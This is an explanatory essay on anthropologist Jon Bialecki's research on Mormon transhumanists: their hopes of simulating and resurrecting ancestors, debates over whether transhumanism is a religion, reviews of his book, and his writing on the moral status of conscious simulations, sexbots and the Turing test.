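The church has since built a large system around these records. FamilySearch, its free genealogy site, has information on some eight billion names. Church members who enter their membership number see an extra "Temple" tab, where they can choose an ancestor and print a barcoded card to take to the temple. A Mormon friend of Bialecki's calls the site "Necro-Facebook". The church keeps the original microfilm in a vault inside a granite mountain near Salt Lake City, behind a 14-ton door. A 1979 church publication described the vault as the place "where a billion people 'live'".

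Mormon transhumanists imagine doing more with such records. Ancestry.com, a commercial genealogy company started by two BYU graduates, has reconstructed partial genomes of nineteenth-century people using only their descendants' DNA and family trees. Some of its programmers and some Mormon transhumanists, groups that overlap, speculate about using this information to simulate their ancestors and talk to them. Members who think our world is a simulation regard a simulated ancestor as a resurrected one. A few have suggested that 3D printing could then bring the ancestor into this world.

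Bialecki noticed that Mormon transhumanists seldom worry that the result would be only a copy. He attributes this to the Mormon tendency to let the record determine what is true. This explanation is not very convincing, because secular transhumanists, as he describes them, have no reason to worry about copies either. They think a person is a set of information and would still be the same person after being uploaded to a computer.

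He has better evidence from cryonics. Many MTA members intend to be frozen, and several have bought "family plans". Some advocates of cryonics now think of the frozen body as a backup that holds enough information to build a new body. Bialecki asked Mormon transhumanists what would then happen to the old body, and more than once they said the new body would probably include some of its material. This is not technically necessary, but it would give the revived person a feeling of continuity. Bialecki knows of no secular transhumanist who has proposed it. The evidence comes from only a few conversations, but what happens to the old body is a good example of the new questions he expects when possibility spaces overlap.

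### Is transhumanism a religion?

Many scholars think secular transhumanists are religious without admitting it. Robert Geraci compares their hopes for immortality with Christian ones, and their stories about rapidly improving artificial intelligence with the apocalypse. Hava Tirosh-Samuelson calls transhumanism a "secular faith" and a new religious movement. She points out that Julian Huxley, the biologist usually credited with coining the word in 1957, wanted a "religion without revelation".

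Bialecki sees a "purposefully cruel irony" in telling people who reject religion, sometimes vehemently, that they are religious. He prefers the anthropologist Abou Farman's account, which argues that transhumanism became possible only after secularism ended religion's monopoly on ultimate questions. People could then look to science for answers too, but those answers were bleak: consciousness stops at death, the species will probably die out, and the universe will run down. Transhumanists look for something more hopeful within the limits of science and engineering.

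In 2016 Bialecki had told the MTA, half joking, that according to this kind of theory they shouldn't exist. In the 2025 article he used the group as evidence for the theory. He reasoned that if Farman is right, religious transhumanists should imagine the future differently from secular ones, and he found that they do. They want to resurrect everyone, which few secular transhumanists care much about, and they think of information as a physical archive, while secular ones think that everything is information. Bialecki concluded that secular transhumanism is not a religion in disguise.

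One comparison group can't show this. Catholics and Buddhists are both religious, and they also imagine the future differently from each other. The differences may come from Mormonism's unusual records and its materialism, and have little to do with religion in general. Bialecki partly concedes this when he limits his claim to what happens "when this religion enters the picture". A better test would be to add the Buddhist, Muslim, Hindu and Protestant transhumanists he mentions, and look for something all the religious groups share that secular transhumanists lack. Universal resurrection may not qualify, because a few secular transhumanists also advocate it.

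The answer also depends on how one defines religion. The broad definition in Bialecki's first book could easily include atheists waiting for a superintelligence. In the article he adopts Farman's narrower usage, in which religion is a local category with a particular history.

Horváth and Lovász (2026), in *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, define religious experience very broadly, using a definition from the philosopher William James. They look for experiences that are hard to put into words, seem to reveal something, don't last, and feel as if they come from outside. They find one in Bialecki's book, where a Mormon transhumanist describes complications in childbirth and a growing fondness for the machines that "brought my son life". Horváth and Lovász conclude that transhumanism can function as a religion. But this person already belonged to a religious group, so the case is weak evidence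 about secular transhumanists.

They also discuss Boris Rähme, who rejects the religious label and more usefully distinguishes moderate transhumanists, who want to extend existing ways of enhancing people, from "profuse" ones, who speculate about hypothetical technologies. Scholars who call transhumanism a religion mostly have the profuse kind in mind.

Bialecki finds the question "somewhat uninteresting" as a matter of classification. He is more convincing on what religion changes for religious transhumanists.

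### Reviews

Reviewers of *Machines for Making Gods* were more concerned with its difficulty and its picture of Mormons. In *Mormon Transhumanists*, a review in the Mormon journal *Dialogue*, Leverage (2025) complained that the book's use of Lévi-Strauss and Bergson makes an already complicated subject harder. Bialecki suggests that some readers skip the theory, but Leverage objected that they would then miss the book's main idea.

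Megan Leverage had also written the blog essay about *Ex Machina* that Bialecki criticised in his 2016 talk. In her review she called his discussion of gender and sexuality his greatest contribution, and accepted his finding that some members had joined because the MTA offered an answer to the church's racism, sexism and treatment of LGBTQ people. She wrote that for these members, Mormon transhumanism is about morals rather than knowledge.

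She wanted Bialecki to say more about race. In 2013 she had seen members in online discussions reinterpret Book of Mormon passages that link righteousness to lighter skin, reading the lightening as electronic illumination. This would have been a good case for Bialecki because it shows that speculation can also give an embarrassing scripture a more acceptable meaning.

Ryan Fairchild, a technology lawyer and church member, mostly recognised his own experience in the book. In Wayfare's *Charitable Cyborgs*, he worried mainly about the transhumanists' faith in technology. He doubted that any device or pill could replace the work of learning charity by feeding the hungry and comforting people who suffer. He also feared that people who think about the far future, or about leaving their bodies, might neglect this work.

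A reply posted beneath the review on the MTA's behalf quoted the MTA's affirmation, which calls science and technology "among the means ordained of God". The reply stressed the word "among", since faith, hope and love are necessary too. This answers the charge that members expect technology alone to save them. The reply added that bodies would matter just as much in a simulated world. It also said that members care deeply about present problems, but gave no evidence of how they spend their time.

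The quotes that Fordham University Press chose from academic journals are warm. The one from *Nova Religio*, where Bowman (2022) reviewed the book, calls it an "extraordinary accomplishment". According to the quote from *Mormon Studies Review*, where Blankholm (2024) reviewed it, the book shows why scholars of religion should take Mormon theology seriously. H-Net Reviews called it "readable and engaging", though Leverage would dispute that.

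Adam McLain made the most serious criticism in a 2023 review for Reading Religion. He thought Bialecki had relied on scripture and official teaching for his account of Mormonism, and so had understated its diversity. For the chapter on queer polygamy, Bialecki interviewed Ostler and the historian Lindsay Hansen Park, but he did not explore how other Latter-day Saints feel about the prospect of polygamy in eternity. The criticism is awkward for Bialecki, an anthropologist who had warned the MTA about critics who work from texts. McLain didn't think the problem harmed the book, because it is mainly about Mormon transhumanists. But Bialecki identifies what is new about them partly by comparing them with other Mormons, so he needs an accurate picture of those Mormons.

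## What Bialecki has written about artificial intelligence

Most of Bialecki's writing on artificial intelligence concerns what people would owe a mind they had made. He discussed this question in *Gods, AIs, and Mormon Transhumanism*, a 2019 essay for the *Platypus* blog that draws on his fieldwork with the MTA. Its main example is a simulated celebrity that someone uses for sex.

The example comes from Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. In a dialogue between characters living at different times, Kurzweil suggests that virtual reality will lead to the legalisation of sex work, because the people involved won't have to be in the same place. He then suggests that users may not need a human partner, and could choose a simulated celebrity instead. Bialecki says secular transhumanists aren't fixated on this idea, though versions of it appear in science fiction and in other futurists'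 predictions.

### Worrying about the user or the simulation

Christopher Benek, a Presbyterian pastor who helped found the Christian Transhumanist Association, worried about how sex robots would affect their users. In The Christian Post's *Is It OK to Have Sex With a Robot?*, he predicted that people would make idols of the robots to fill an emptiness in their lives, as others do with drugs or food, and said that by doing this "we dehumanize ourselves". In the article that Bialecki discusses, Benek also feared that the robots would feed sex addiction and interfere with human relationships.

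At the MTA's 2015 conference, a board member contrasted Benek with Kurzweil to show what religious transhumanists could add to debates about ethics. Other members, including the association's president at the time, brought up the example several times that day to make a different point: using the celebrity this way violated its agency, meaning its ability to choose for itself. One early member said this was what "Silicon Valley cannot grasp".

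Bialecki later raised the problem in some of his interviews with members. He doesn't say how many people he asked or how many gave each answer. He reports that they disagreed politely about deepfakes, videos that put one person's face on another person's body, usually in pornography. They argued over whether people could make such images for private use, and even over whether a purely mental fantasy could insult the other person's spirit. But everything he had seen or heard from members about conscious simulations "read like settled law": the simulations had rights and were not just tools.

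Bialecki found this agreement remarkable in such a freethinking group. It is less remarkable than he suggests, because many people with no religious beliefs would also say that a conscious being has rights. Benek himself speculated that people might owe a moral duty to sex robots that became sufficiently self-aware, so he and the MTA members differed mainly in emphasis. Bialecki also doesn't report asking secular transhumanists the same question. His evidence about them is mostly Kurzweil's dialogue, which shows what one famous transhumanist overlooked but not how others would answer.

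### From Mormon gods to simulated people

Bialecki explains the members' view through Mormon cosmology. He doesn't set it out as a formal argument, but the reasoning he attributes to them goes roughly like this:

1. God and a Heavenly Mother form their spirit children by gathering "intelligences", which have always existed, and they care for these children.
2. Humans may become gods and make minds of their own.
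3. Humans may themselves be simulations, so a simulated mind need not be a different kind of thing from a human one.
4. A conscious simulation therefore has rights, and its maker has duties to it.

Mormons disagree about what the "intelligences" are. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *The redemption of artificial intelligence* (2015) describes three accounts. In the most widely accepted, intelligence is a kind of eternal spirit matter with no personal identity, and individuals begin when heavenly parents beget them as spirits. In the next most common, each person has always existed as a person. In the third, which is rare, all matter is slightly intelligent, and persons emerge when it is organised in the right way.

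Bialecki uses these accounts to test another of Benek's arguments. Benek had suggested that humans are artificial intelligences because God made them, so if God means to redeem humans, being artificial is no reason to exclude other kinds of artificial intelligence. Bialecki concludes that this argument works poorly for Mormons. People whom God begot are not artificial, because children are the same kind of being as their parents, and people who have always existed were never created. The argument works better on the rare account, where God at least shapes how minds develop.

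This is also a problem for Bialecki's explanation. A programmer who builds a mind isn't begetting a child, and if persons have always existed, no programmer can create one. Perhaps an existing intelligence could inhabit a computer as it does a body, but that would need further argument. Only the rare account fits a mind that emerges from well-organised hardware.

The post's own reason for including AI in God's plan is that all matter can become sacred. It ends with the claim that no intelligence is "artificial". This view is generous, but it doesn't explain why MTA members treated consciousness as the dividing line, because if everything deserves care, an unconscious sex doll does too.

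The idea that humans may become gods comes from a funeral sermon that Joseph Smith gave three months before a mob killed him. The sermon has been very influential, though the church never made it scripture. Some MTA members who doubt that God exists still treat it as an ethical guide for people who are about to acquire godlike powers.

The cosmology is an ambiguous guide to treating simulated people, though. In the version Bialecki summarises, God sends his spirit children to earth with no memory of their earlier lives, to test how they choose. A programmer who followed this example could make simulated people suffer a great deal, but could not take away their choices. Members objected to the loss of choice in the case of the celebrity, who was designed for sex and never had the chance to refuse. In his 2025 article, Bialecki puts free agency at the centre of how Mormons imagine the last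 things, and notes that Mormon transhumanists think people would still have free will inside a simulation. Agency may therefore explain the members' view better than the rest of the cosmology does.

The simulation hypothesis adds less to the case for the rights of conscious simulations than it seems to. Bialecki says it would be hard to overstate how central the hypothesis is, but he acknowledges that not all members accept it. Some prefer the idea that someone made this universe physically, as a "pocket universe", and many don't care how it began. If members who doubt or ignore the hypothesis still agree that conscious simulations have rights, they must have some other reason.

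The hypothesis also assumes that a simulation can be conscious. Anyone who thinks a computer can't have experiences will reject the idea that we live in one, and will see no victim in Kurzweil's scenario. Members' conclusion applies only if the simulation is conscious, and the cosmology includes no way for a programmer to find out.

An engineer at Ancestry.com gave Bialecki a more practical version of the problem. He mentioned that people in the office had talked about simulating customers' ancestors, then began to worry about the legal position of the simulations, which might be sentient, or "pseudo-sentient", but would also be the company's intellectual property. He cited a story by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang about the same difficulty. This is the essay's best evidence that the concern goes beyond one lurid example, because the engineer was talking about his own employer's data.

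### The Turing test and the trolley problem

In 2023 Bialecki returned to the subject in "Sexbots Playing the Imitation Game", a nine-page article in the journal *Social Analysis*. Bialecki also gave a lecture with the same title at Drake University, to which Seth Villegas responded. The imitation game is Alan Turing's name for the test now called the Turing test. A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine does well if the judge can't tell which is which.

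People usually treat the imitation game as a test of whether machines can think. According to *Sexbots Playing the Imitation Game* (2023), The Comparison Project's announcement of his lecture, Bialecki argued that it is also implicitly a test of what we may owe them, and that the public argument over whether ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot were sentient had obscured this. The announcement also says that Mormon transhumanists tend to be "sharply opposed" to creating sexbots and similar beings. Opposing their creation goes further than saying they would have rights once they existed.

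The article compares a dilemma discussed in the MTA with the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. In *Off the Rails*, Heywood and Reed (2023) introduce the set of articles that includes Bialecki's and explain that philosophers invented the problem to do more than find out what people would do. Philosophers also compare people's answers with their answers to a slightly different case, and ask why the answers differ.

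Anthropologists tend to dislike such puzzles because the characters have no history and no relationships. Webb Keane, who also questioned Bialecki's first book, has complained that the puzzles focus on one person's decision at one moment, though much of ethical life is not like that. Heywood and Reed reply that the simplification is deliberate. They also point out that people outside universities reason with invented cases, so anthropologists ought to study how they do it.

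The MTA is a good place to study it. Members disagreed about a deepfake but agreed about a conscious simulation, although someone might use both for the same purpose. Their answers changed when one feature of the case changed, and philosophers vary trolley problems in the same way. Bialecki's article also discusses the either/or choice in these dilemmas, and here the comparison fits less well. The Ancestry.com engineer's word "pseudo-sentient" suggests that some simulations might fall between sentient and not sentient, and a yes-or-no test would be a poor guide to how to treat them.

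The Turing test has a further problem as a moral test. It measures conversation, but members' reasoning depends on consciousness, which the test can't establish. A machine might imitate a person perfectly and feel nothing, or be conscious and very bad at conversation. If a machine passes, people may still have a reason to be careful, especially before doing something to it that they would never do to a person. This claim is weaker than saying that the test settles what we owe the machine, but it is easier to defend.

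### Could anthropologists study posthumans?

In his earlier talk *After Anthropos*, Bialecki suggested a different test. If anthropologists could no longer study a transformed people, or even imagine how to, this might be a sign that the people were no longer human.

He tried the test on two cases. One was the economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, which describes a society of computer emulations of people who were once alive. The emulations think far faster than we do, but they do so together and still have something recognisable as a society and a culture. They pass the test because an emulated anthropologist could live among them and take notes.

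The other case came from the philosopher Paul Churchland. Some people are born without the corpus callosum, the main connection between the two halves of the brain, and show no obvious impairment because the halves learn to communicate in other ways. Churchland wondered whether separate brains could learn to work together like this through a technical link. Bialecki thought people joined like this would fail his test, because their language would become neural activity and their culture habit. An anthropologist could get to know the group only by joining it, and any account they then wrote would be autobiography.

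Bialecki didn't think this would necessarily be bad, and said that a mind with perfect empathy between its parts might be an ethical achievement. He also noted that his results were strange, since digital beings who live through ages in what we experience as seconds would count as human, while biological people with a fairly small brain modification would not.

The test is ingenious, but the joined brains may pass it. If there were several such groups, they might talk to one another, and one group could study the others. A researcher might also join a group for a while and then disconnect. Bialecki had valued the tacit knowledge he gained through his own body in the Vineyard, and joining a group would be an extreme way of gaining such knowledge.

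It is also unclear whether anthropology singles out humans. In the introduction to their *Platypus* series on transhumanism, Bialecki and Ian Lowrie say that anthropologists already study other species and technical systems alongside people. Bialecki could answer that his test requires taking part as a peer, which nobody can do with a power grid. Even so, we would learn little about rights from the test. Churchland's joined brains could be conscious, and on the MTA members' view they would then have rights, whether or not an anthropologist could study them.

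At the end of the talk, Bialecki asked how God would do. He pointed to nineteenth-century Mormon speculation about how the gods relate to one another and socialise. Gods who socialise could, in principle, have an ethnographer.

### Bialecki's own views on AI

Bialecki rarely says what he thinks about AI. His clearest statement comes at the end of the 2019 essay, where he argues that religious criticism of AI has more to offer than "mere Luddism". He writes that some religious critics are unafraid of playing God but take seriously the responsibilities that come with it. The MTA members are a fair example, since they noticed a possible victim in a scenario where Kurzweil had seen only a new kind of entertainment, though it is harder to show that they needed religion to notice this.

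He also suggested that members who work in the technology industry probably treat the AI systems they build with more fellow feeling than one might expect, but he offered no observations of them at work. He called those systems simple, which was fair in 2019 but no longer is, so his suggestion about how members treat them is now well worth testing.

On the podcast Scholars & Saints, Bialecki explained the transhumanist expectation that a machine as intelligent as a person would improve itself, or design a better successor, and quickly reach godlike intelligence. Transhumanists hope that such machines will look after humans or merge with them. Bialecki did not say whether he shared these hopes. In the same explanation, he remarked that there is "a lot of misunderstanding about what artificial intelligence is", but did not say what people get wrong. He does not appear to have taken a public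 position on AI risk, alignment or regulation.

He may say more in his planned book on religion and AI, for which UC San Diego gives no title or publication date.
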